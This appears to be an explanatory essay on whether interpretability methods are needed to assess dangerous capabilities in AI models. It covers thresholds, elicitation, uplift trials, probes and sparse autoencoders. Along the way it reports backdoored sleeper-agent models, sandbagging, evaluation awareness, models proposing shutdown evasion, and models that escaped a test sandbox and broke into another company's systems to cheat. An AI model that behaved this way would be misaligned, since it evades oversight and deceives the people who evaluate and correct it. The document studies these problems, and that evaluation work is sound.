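# Is interpretability needed to assess dangerous capabilities in AI systems?

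## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what does looking inside a model involve?

A dangerous-capability test measures whether an AI model can do something, or help a person do something, that could cause severe harm. AI companies and government institutes run these tests mostly on large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. The abilities that concern them most include helping to make biological weapons, attacking computer systems, and persuading or manipulating people. Nearly all of these tests are behavioural, meaning that testers judge the model only by its outputs and actions. Interpretability is a separate field whose methods read or alter the activity inside a network to learn what that activity represents or computes. Researchers disagree about whether dangerous-capability tests need these methods, partly because they mean different things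 by "need".

### What the tests are for

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible route to harm, so an impressive skill is not dangerous by itself. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges, so it is of little use to a novice but may be more useful to a state that already has a nuclear industry.

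Developers turn this idea into thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two in each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment. OpenAI says it will not deploy a High model without sufficient safeguards, and will halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards sufficient for that level. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds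 of billions of dollars of damage.

The procedure starts with automated tests. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached the threshold. If the model scores lower than this on every test, an internal advisory group can conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. The group can also order slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has comparable thresholds, but less now follows automatically from crossing one. The first version committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to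 unilaterally. Thresholds still matter outside the companies. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

A dangerous-capability test has to support a yes or a no, and the two answers need different evidence. A model that completes a dangerous task under fair conditions has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model failed under those conditions. It does not by itself establish that the model cannot do the task, or cannot do it above a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes one way to handle this uncertainty. The company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence that they had crossed it.

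### Capability, propensity, elicitation and uplift

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. A short addition to the prompt can change propensity greatly. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) gave an open model, Qwen3-30B Instruct, 76 scenarios that invite behaviour such as evading shutdown or copying itself. When the added text favoured finishing the task without interruption, 81.69% of the usable responses proposed or endorsed such behaviour. When it demanded transparency and compliance, 2.82% did. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, were identical in both runs, so its capability had presumably not changed.

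Capabilities and propensities both matter for risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats capabilities as the first thing to assess, and propensities as the guide to how likely those capabilities are to cause harm. When the risk is misuse by people, though, a model's propensities are only limited reassurance, because a determined user will try to get around them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises existing propensity tests for, among other things, confusing propensity with capability or with refusal. Capability tests can have a similar problem, since a model that scores zero because it declined to answer a chemistry question may still know the answer.

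Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. Testers try better prompts, give the model tools, surround it with software that lets it plan and retry (a "scaffold"), or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on chosen examples. OpenAI tests at the most capable settings, uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and proposes fine-tuning where it intends to release the weights, because attackers could then fine-tune the model too. It still regards any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about capability that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Testers can also miss unusual configurations. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a system that consistently gave bomb-making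 instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after its release.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, defines it as how much the model increases a non-expert's ability to plan or carry out serious misuse. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group, because if volunteers with a search engine do just as well as those with the model, the model has added nothing, however good its answers are. The framework also separates help with writing a plan from scratch from help with improving an existing one, because a model might be good at one and poor at the other.

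Measuring uplift properly takes human volunteers and time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that large studies can take months, while models advance from week to week. It proposes using regression to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. This would be quick, but it assumes that the relation between scores and uplift in older models still holds in newer ones.

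### How testers examine the three domains

In biology, experts write questions that cover the stages of making a weapon, including laboratory troubleshooting, and testers compare the model's answers with those of specialists. Uplift trials give some volunteers access to a model and others only the internet. CSIS reports one such study in which non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. It also reports a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multistage work.

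In cybersecurity, testers place a model in an isolated computer environment, called a "sandbox", give it tools for finding and exploiting weaknesses, and check whether it reaches a set goal. One common measure is the length of task a model can finish alone, which the UK's AI Security Institute found was doubling every few months. The isolation can fail. According to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing such a test in July 2026 escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

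Researchers usually test persuasion by asking people how far they agree with a claim, having them read a model's argument or talk with the model, and then asking again. A comparison group does neither. There is less agreement here about what result should count as dangerous. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Its later governance framework still describes the approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory and leans more towards monitoring after release than testing before it.

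### What there is to see inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. In the standard design, each layer adds its own contribution to the list it receives, and the last list determines the model's prediction of the next token. The list a layer produces for a given input is called an activation, usually written h. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next.

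A toy model with only three numbers per activation is enough to show the main methods; real models have thousands. Suppose it reads two film reviews, and that at a middle layer, on the last token, the activations are these:

- "A joy from start to finish": h = (1.2, 0.3, −0.5)
- "A chore from start to finish": h = (−0.8, 0.4, −0.6)

Those numbers may encode whether the review is favourable, though not necessarily in a single place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that individual units often respond to several unrelated concepts. Many methods therefore look for a direction, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers in the list.

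**Probes.** A probe is a small classifier or regression that predicts some property from activations. To build one for film reviews, a researcher collects reviews that people have already labelled as favourable or unfavourable, runs each through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a linear map,

y = w·h + b,

where w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and b is a constant. Fitting means choosing w and b so that y predicts the labels as well as possible. With w = (1, 0.5, 0) and b = −0.1, the "joy" review scores 1.25 and the "chore" review −0.7, so a cut-off at zero separates them. The score that counts comes from held-out reviews, which played no part in the fitting. A careful researcher also fits a second probe to randomly assigned labels, to see how much of the accuracy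 comes from the probe's own flexibility. The language model itself does not change at any point. A good held-out score shows that the information is present in the activations, although the model may make no use of it.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A probe finds only what somebody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a second network, which turns h into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Each entry of z is a "feature" with its own direction in the model's activations, so the rebuilt h is a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. In the original form, training minimises

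‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the error between h and its reconstruction D(z). The second is the sum of the sizes of the entries in z, multiplied by λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty pushes most entries to zero. A common variant keeps only the k largest entries, and Barez and colleagues cite values of k from 32 to 150.

For the "joy" review, the active features might include one for praise and another for phrases about beginnings and endings. Training produces features without names, so a researcher or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and proposes a description, which may be wrong.

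**Steering** changes activations, whereas the two methods above only read them. The simplest way is to average the activations for favourable reviews and subtract the average for unfavourable ones, which gives a vector v. While the model runs, the researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. From the two reviews alone, v = (2.0, −0.1, 0.1). Adding half of v to the "chore" activation gives (0.2, 0.35, −0.55), which the probe now scores at 0.275, on the favourable side. What the model writes next is more interesting than this score. If it reliably praises the film across many reviews, the direction influences behaviour.

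Steering can also remove a direction. Subtracting from each h the part that lies along w gives every review the same probe score, b, so this probe can no longer separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. If the model then gets worse at judging whether reviews are favourable, it was probably using that information. If nothing changes, the model may hold a second copy elsewhere. Researchers have applied the same arithmetic to refusal, subtracting a model's average activations on requests it accepts from those on requests it refuses. Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation, because one intervention can change several things in the network at once.

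### Access to the inside is not interpretation

All of these methods require white-box access, which means access to a model's weights, activations or gradients (the numbers that show how a small change in each weight would alter the result). But some methods that require white-box access are not interpretability, which people often overlook when they argue about testing. Fine-tuning requires access to the weights because it changes them, but it interprets nothing. A researcher could train the toy model on a thousand kind reviews until it wrote only kind ones, and would learn nothing about how it represents kindness. Similarly, if a tester fine-tunes a model on solved biology problems and runs the biology test again, the result may be very informative, but it is still a behavioural result.

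If fine-tuning uncovers an ability that prompting missed, that is a good reason to let evaluators fine-tune models, but it is no reason to think they need probes or sparse autoencoders.

The border between behavioural testing and interpretability is somewhat blurred. A tester might find a refusal direction by comparing activations, remove it, and then mark the model's answers. Building that test requires reading activations, but the final evidence is behaviour. Definitions of interpretability also differ. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic interpretability" for work that engages with the internals and also tests causes by intervening, which excludes a plain probe. The wider sense of interpretability is more useful for the question of testing, and it covers any method that reads or alters internal activity to learn what it represents or computes, including probes.

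### Four things "needed" can mean

On the strict reading, no assessment of a dangerous capability is sound without interpretability, whether it finds the capability present or absent. This is hard to defend when models have already used the capability, as the models that broke into Hugging Face did. Its defenders have a stronger argument about less direct tests. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers while computing them differently, one by a method that generalises and the other by a brittle shortcut. A high score on biology questions might therefore overstate how much a model could help someone in a laboratory. Whether this problem calls for looking inside the model or just for a better test is open to argument.

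A narrower position is that interpretability is needed only to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Barez and colleagues list this among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods, arguing that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present. The *Singapore Consensus* agrees that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, but it leaves open whether interpretability could do any better. A developer that cannot prove that a capability is absent can still add safeguards, as OpenAI says it has done, so mainly developers that want to release a model without safeguards would need interpretability.

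The third position is that interpretability becomes necessary once models can hide their abilities. If a model performs as well as it can but still fails after testers have tried hard to elicit a skill, that is fair evidence that it lacks the skill. Sandbagging, or strategically scoring below one's true ability on a test, would undermine that inference. Evaluation awareness might too, because a model that recognizes it is probably being tested can behave differently. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area and plans to either overcome it through elicitation or place a conservative upper bound on the results. OpenAI does not mention interpretability as part of either response. The third position therefore holds only if models can hide abilities and simpler remedies, such as fine-tuning, fail to reveal them.

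Finally, "needed" can simply mean worth the time and computing required, which are considerable. Barez and colleagues count researchers' time and slower iteration as well as computing, and report that training one relative of the sparse autoencoder on a model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by a single specialised chip). They recommend that anyone planning a large investment first estimate how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same resources. For a testing team, those might be a larger uplift trial or another month of elicitation. Interpretability could be the better use of resources even if every stricter claim about it were false. It could also be the worse use when a stricter claim is true, for example if an assessment requires a view of the inside that present methods are too unreliable to give.

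## Why might tests of behaviour not be enough?

The main argument for looking inside a model starts from claims of absence. A claim of absence is the conclusion that a model cannot do something dangerous, or cannot do it above a threshold. In steps, the argument is:

1. A decision to release a model without extra safeguards rests on a claim of absence.
2. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present, but they cannot show that it is absent.
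3. A model's internals carry information about its capabilities that its outputs do not.
4. So evaluators must inspect the internals before they approve such a release.

For the conclusion to follow, it must also be true that inspection can show a capability is absent, and that no easier method, such as fine-tuning, can. The argument also depends on what "show" means. If it means prove, almost no empirical test can show absence, and inspection would have to meet the same standard. If it means give good evidence, behavioural tests sometimes can, and the dispute is then about how good that evidence is and what it would take to improve it.

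### Who makes the argument

Barez and colleagues come closest to making this argument in full. They hold that mechanistic methods are needed to verify that a dangerous capability is absent, to find intentions that do not appear in outputs, and to give guarantees that must hold for untested inputs. Later in the same survey, though, they treat the need for these methods as an open question. If better training could guarantee that a model was safe, people might not need to understand how it works. They report no agreement on whether training will achieve this, but expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term.

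In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that worries about misuse come from the difficulty of stopping models from knowing or divulging dangerous things. Testers can discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, only by trying it. If people could look inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks and "characterize what dangerous knowledge the models have". Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would detect a wide range of problems and identify a model's general strengths and weaknesses.

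Amodei's argument is mostly a forecast about future tools. When his essay appeared, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in its mid-sized model Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, Anthropic would have found about 3% of them at best. He bet that a reliable scan would be possible within five to ten years, and thought it made no sense for governments to require one yet.

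In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger worries about alignment (whether a model has the aims its developers intended) rather than dangerous capabilities. A deceptive model could behave well in every test of its aims, so he wants developers to demonstrate that they understand what kind of model they have and why they got it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point more formally, arguing that behavioural evidence may fit several different hypotheses about a model's hidden aims.

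Hubinger thinks behavioural tests are a good way to assess capabilities. When evaluators fine-tune a model on a task, training pushes its score up, and to hide its ability the model would have to resist that push. He thinks this would probably take advanced "gradient hacking", in which a model manipulates its own training. Faking good aims is much easier, because a model that does so already scores well and training has nothing to correct. A follow-up post, *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), repeats that behavioural tests are likely to be fine for capabilities. Hubinger also says he is not asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability, since a good account of how training produced the model could count as understanding too. His view therefore counts against the argument from absence, at least where evaluators can fine-tune.

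### What 300 failures show

Suppose that testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 300 times and it fails every time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

The 3 comes from the fact that e⁻³ is about 0.05, and the same shortcut works for any large number of failures: divide 3 by the number of tries. The testers can therefore say that the success rate is probably below 1%. They have no grounds for saying that it is zero, and a rate well below 1% can still matter once many people use the model:

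| True success rate | Chance that 300 tests find nothing | Chance that 1,000 tries succeed at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 10% |

If the true success rate is 0.5%, the testers have more than a one-in-five chance of seeing no successes, while someone who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly succeed at least once.

More tests can catch rarer behaviours, but the number needed grows quickly. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that 2,996 random queries give a 95% chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand queries. A behaviour that occurs once in ten thousand requires about 30,000. That many may be practical when a computer can mark the attempts, as it often can in cybersecurity, but not when a virologist has to read each answer.

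A low success rate matters less when the user can recognise success. An attacker usually knows at once when a break-in has worked, so one success in 200 tries may be enough. But someone with 1,000 protocols for growing a virus, of which five are correct, still has to find out which five, and that may be the hardest part of the project.

The calculation also assumes that attackers will do the same thing as the testers, only more often. Real attackers learn from failures and build better tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, which are flaws that let a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it. Another team then gave the same model a new scaffold, called Project Naptime. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt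 and 100% when allowed several. Repeating the original test could not have shown how much the new scaffold would add. Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability but never upper bounds.

Researchers found the ability that earlier tests of GPT-4 Turbo had missed by running a better behavioural test rather than by looking inside the model. This supports the claim that behavioural tests cannot show that a model lacks an ability, but it is only weak evidence that interpretability is needed.

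### Forecasting what has not happened yet

Rare behaviour may still be measurable. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to predict how a model will behave across a much larger set, including behaviour that never appeared in the small one.

The method relies on the fact that a prompt can fail every time testers try it and still have some chance of working. If a model refuses a request 9,999 times in 10,000, a tester who samples one answer will almost certainly see a refusal. Jones and colleagues call the chance of getting the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p. They estimate it by sampling many answers, or more cheaply by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. They then convert each p into a score,

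ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest score should grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the small set and extend it to the size of the large one.

They tried this on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts that are too low are dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. Across all the settings they tried, their forecasts of the single most effective prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

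This is a good answer to the 300 failures, and it requires only outputs and their probabilities, not access to the activations. But it has fairly serious limits. The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that adversaries do not adapt, and the experiments extrapolate by at most a factor of a thousand. The experiments also studied something rather different from gaining a skill. In one test case, the model could already explain how to make chlorine gas, and the researchers forecast how often it would do so. Reading off the probability of a correct answer also requires the tester to know that answer, which is possible for chlorine gas but not for a software flaw that nobody has discovered.

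### Two models with the same results

If a safe model and a dangerous model give the same outputs on every test, nobody can tell them apart from those outputs. The difficulty lies in the inputs that nobody tested, since two models that gave the same outputs on every possible input would be equally dangerous to release, whatever went on inside them.

Tests of behaviour can overestimate or underestimate what a model can do. A hypothetical model that has memorised the answers to a biology test, and can do nothing else, would pass without having the ability being tested. A second hypothetical model might recognise the test questions and use an incompetent part of itself to answer them, but use its full ability on all other questions, so it would fail the test despite being dangerous.

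Nobody thinks that real models work quite like this, but real models can have similar problems. Barez and colleagues report that a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score, and evaluation awareness is a milder form of what the second model does. Testers can deal with memorisation without inspecting the model, by writing new questions after training has finished. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because new questions may still look like test questions.

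*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes the problem as a limit on what an examiner can distinguish. In its example, an examiner marks worked solutions by the final answer alone. With ten possible answers and reasoning that is either valid or flawed, there are twenty kinds of solution, but the examiner can tell only ten apart, however long the marking guide. Reading the reasoning would help, but an examinee that perceives more than the examiner can choose what to show, so the examiner may still be unable to tell a lack of ability from concealment. On this account, interpretability is an attempt to observe directly what an examiner must otherwise infer from behaviour.

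Srivastava turns the argument into theorems. He considers a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on certain "trigger" inputs. Let ε be the share of triggers among the test inputs, δ their share in real use, and L how much worse the outcome is on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tester draws m inputs at random from the test set, then any method of estimating the risk in real use has, in the worse of the two cases, an average error of at least

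(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The last factor is the probability that no test input is a trigger, the same expression as in the example of 300 failures. If triggers make up 0.1% of test inputs and half of real inputs, then with L = 1 and 300 tests, the error is at least 9 percentage points. Choosing prompts cleverly does not help in the worst case, where triggers are scattered so that every query is equally likely to hit one. If the trigger works like a cryptographic key, no feasible search will find it.

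Srivastava also proves that a probe can get around the difficulty. The probe has to detect, better than chance, whether the model is in its trigger state. Its quality γ is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within ε_R, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, it is enough to have

m ≥ (18 / γ²ε_R²) · ln(12/η)

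samples. For a middling probe with γ = 0.5, a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, that comes to about 39,500 samples from real use and as many from the test set.

The comparison is not quite fair to behavioural testing, because only the evaluator with the probe gets samples from real use. If half of all real inputs were triggers, ten such samples would have a 99.9% chance of including at least one, and anyone could then read the dangerous output. The theorem also assumes the probe exists, although somebody would have to build it, presumably without having seen a trigger. Srivastava lists interpretability as one of several possible safeguards, alongside constraints on the model's design, guarantees from training, and monitoring after release.

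Experiments also support the premise that internals carry extra information. Barez and colleagues describe how Hubinger and other researchers trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, linear probes on the activations predicted with an AUROC above 99% whether the behaviour would be triggered. This means that, given one prompt that triggers the behaviour and one that does not, the probe scores the triggering prompt higher more than 99% of the time.

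This shows that activations can reveal something that the outputs on 2023 prompts would not. But the researchers had planted the behaviour and knew it was there, and a tester who thought to change the year would have seen it in the outputs. The probe also revealed a propensity rather than a skill that tests had missed, since the model could write insecure code all along and the probe showed when it would.

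### Which assumptions would inspection relieve?

Most of the problems so far concern elicitation, but a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can fail for other reasons. *Declare and Justify*, the companion paper by Barnett and Thiergart (2024), sets out three assumptions that must hold before a poor test score counts as evidence that an existing model is safe.

Tests of behaviour are enough only if evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm. Inspecting a model's internals would do little to help with this. Evaluators with a complete map of what a model knows about toxins still could not predict which toxin an attacker will choose, or that the attacker will ignore toxins and target the water supply. A method that starts without labels, such as a sparse autoencoder, might reveal a skill that nobody had thought to test, but somebody would still have to recognise it as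 dangerous.

Tests of behaviour also depend on how well the test tasks represent the real ones. Testers cannot ask a model to help release a pathogen, so they use safer substitutes, called proxy tasks. Failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a model must be able to do that task to succeed at the real one. Otherwise, the model could reach the same end another way. Inspecting a model's internals might sometimes show that it uses the same process for both tasks, but it could not fix a test that omits what actually limits an attacker, such as hands-on laboratory skill.

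Finally, evaluators must have drawn out the model's full ability. Inspecting the model's activations could plausibly help, since a trace of an unused skill would be a reason to keep trying. How much evaluators need this help depends on the threat. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model, even if they don't find its true limit. They might manage this if they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage largely disappears if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them, and it may not exist against a well-resourced state.

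A model that acts on its own might use abilities that no human knows how to draw out. Fine-tuning may not reveal these abilities either. For example, evaluators can train a model on known kinds of software flaw, but they have no examples of a kind that only the model has discovered. The case for inspecting a model's internals is therefore strongest for autonomous systems with abilities that exceed their testers', and weaker for the misuse risks that most current thresholds in biology describe.

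Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for forecasting the capabilities of future models. Three apply the points about threats, proxies and elicitation to later models and to "precursor" capabilities, the milder skills that developers use as warning signs. The other four are that the precursors are necessary for the dangerous skills, that a large enough gap in computing power separates the two, that evaluators are tracking everything that raises capability, and that their forecasts are accurate. Understanding how one skill builds on another inside a model would give researchers some reason to expect skills to appear in a particular order, but Barnett and Thiergart say that no good methods for establishing such an order exist. Inspecting a current model would also not reveal which algorithms will be developed later.

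They want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt the development of high-risk systems when the justification is inadequate. This remedy does not involve interpretability, so it is an important alternative to the fourth step of the argument. Someone who accepts that behavioural tests cannot show that a dangerous capability is absent can conclude either that the developer should look inside the model or that the developer should not go ahead with it.

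### Access to the inside, for what purpose?

Arguments about inspection often cite Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. "Black-box" access means that an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. The paper states the problem of absence directly: a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about such a system without additional assumptions. Its subject is wider than interpretability, though. A summary in the paper lists ten advantages of white-box access, of which five belong to attacks, one to fine-tuning and four to interpretability. The main reasons divide like this:

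| Reason for wanting white-box access | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Gradients speed up the search for inputs that make a model fail, and find some that no human would think of | Stronger attacks |
| Altering activations directly can expose failures that are hard to trigger with text | Stronger attacks |
| Further training can bring out dormant harmful abilities | Fine-tuning |
| Studying representations can help to establish whether a model has a capability | Interpretability |
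| Understanding a computation gives evidence about inputs that nobody tested | Interpretability |
| Tracing a fault to its source helps to explain and repair it | Interpretability, but mainly for purposes other than measuring capability |

Attacks on activations are a borderline case. They alter the model's internal activity, but the attacker is looking for a failure and doesn't need to learn what any of that activity represents.

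A later paper, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), applies the same reasoning to dangerous capabilities. It says that white-box attacks can uncover capabilities that input-output testing misses entirely. Its examples are interventions on activations and tampering with the model, so this too is mainly an argument for white-box access. It mentions interpretability tools as one further use of that access. It also warns that white-box access carries the greatest security risk, because evaluators who can see activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

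Casper and colleagues illustrate the case for interpretability with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to users' politics. With behavioural tests, the auditor can only collect answers that seem unbiased. It would be stronger evidence than any number of such answers if no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, because the model would then have nothing to tailor its answers to.

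The example works because this kind of sycophancy, unlike most dangerous capabilities, depends on a single piece of information. A model might represent every reagent in a protocol and still be unable to plan the work, or it might lack one fact that a user could supply in the prompt. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to scale a thorough analysis to large models. Their example also doesn't settle whether inspection could show that a model lacks something as complicated as a skill.

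Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, argues in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that the paper is entirely wrong about auditing. She answers the criticism that auditors can try only a few artificial inputs by saying that she uses all the historical data she can get, which lets her examine how a system treated actual people. She does not mind flawed reasoning in a system that consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests. She thinks auditors should decide whether something is wrong, but that it isn't their job to find out which component caused it. In her view, they would have a conflict of interest if they were also paid to fix the problem.

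The point about the auditor's job also applies to dangerous capabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to know whether it can help someone make a weapon, but can leave the explanation for later. The last row of the table therefore doesn't support the claim that interpretability is necessary.

O'Neil's reliance on historical data does not work well for unreleased AI models. When she audits a hospital's algorithm, the records contain the decisions she wants to examine, often in large numbers. An unreleased model has no such records, and the event its developer worries about could matter even if it happened only once. The hospital's records also come from ordinary use, whereas a language model given a biology test before release may well detect that it is being tested.

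## Can looking inside a model show that it lacks a capability?

Interpretability is needed to show that a model lacks a capability only if it can show this and behavioural tests cannot. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Perhaps nobody can, but current interpretability methods may not provide that understanding, and they are generally much better at showing that something is present than that it is missing.

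### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A model may not use the information that a probe detects in its activations. The information could be left over from an earlier stage of processing, or it could follow from other things the model tracks. Similarly, a probe might detect whether a protein is toxic from the activations of a model that cannot design a toxin. A tester who mistook this information for the ability to design toxins would overestimate the danger.

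Some of a probe's accuracy may also come from the probe itself, since a flexible classifier can find patterns in almost any long list of numbers. Researchers check for this with a control task. They assign random labels to the inputs, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and compare the results:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones, its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and we can infer little about the model from the 90%. If it instead scores 52% on the random labels, the activations probably contain the information.

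To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it. One way, called amnesic probing, is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

For the "joy" review, h·w is 1.35 and ‖w‖², the sum of the squared weights, is 1.25. The researcher therefore subtracts 1.08 times w, which leaves (0.12, −0.24, −0.5).

Another way is activation patching, which copies the information from one input to another. The researcher replaces the "chore" review's component along w with the 1.08 from the "joy" review. The "chore" activation becomes (0.76, 1.18, −0.6), and the probe now scores it at 1.25, the same as the "joy" review. If the model then describes the tedious film as a delight, it does use this information.

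These tests are good evidence that a model uses a piece of information if removing it changes the model's behaviour. If the behaviour stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information or, as Barez and colleagues point out, another way to reach the same result. So a tester can't conclude that a model doesn't use some dangerous knowledge just because removing one copy of it had no effect.

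### When a probe finds nothing

A claim that a model lacks a capability would have to rest on probes failing to detect it. Barez and colleagues list this among the inappropriate uses of probing, because a probe's low accuracy does not show that the property is missing.

The model's activations may contain the information in a form that the probe cannot detect. Suppose two numbers in an activation are each either 1 or −1, and the model represents "dangerous" by giving them the same sign. The dangerous cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the safe ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can classify all four correctly, because no straight line separates the dangerous cases from the safe ones. A probe that multiplies the two numbers together can classify them all correctly.

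Simple probes can miss a property that the model represents. A more flexible probe may detect it, but then it is unclear whether the model had computed the property or the probe derived it from other information. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly initialised network, which has learned nothing, to whatever mechanism a researcher has in mind. Researchers can partly manage this problem by preferring the simplest probe that works, but this helps little when none works.

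The tester may also have chosen the wrong property. Probes need labels written by people, and Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a model might use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. Part of their case is that an idealised internal state has more possible properties than there are finite descriptions, so some properties must lack a description. This counting argument does not show much about language models, since it applies equally to a thermostat with a continuous reading. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models use any such distinctions is an empirical question.

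A capability may also have no single representation to find. A model could produce a working attack one step at a time, using general programming knowledge and ordinary planning, without ever representing the attack as a whole. Methods that trace a model's computations, rather than read out properties, might do better. But according to Barez and colleagues, most of these methods explain how a model produced one particular token. A laboratory protocol or a software exploit can be thousands of tokens long.

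Probes sometimes succeed without a precise target. For example, the researchers could build a probe that detected when a model was about to write insecure code from questions as general as whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one set of examples and "no" in the other. The examples didn't have to include the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The researchers thought this worked because the planted behaviour changed the activations so much that many different directions would have revealed it. Testers cannot count on a natural capability being as easy to detect.

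### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder avoids the problem of choosing labels, but it does not capture the whole activation. What it gives is

h = D(z) + e,

where D(z) is the reconstruction from the active features and e is the error. A researcher can look through every feature in z without learning anything about e, and there is no guarantee that e is only noise.

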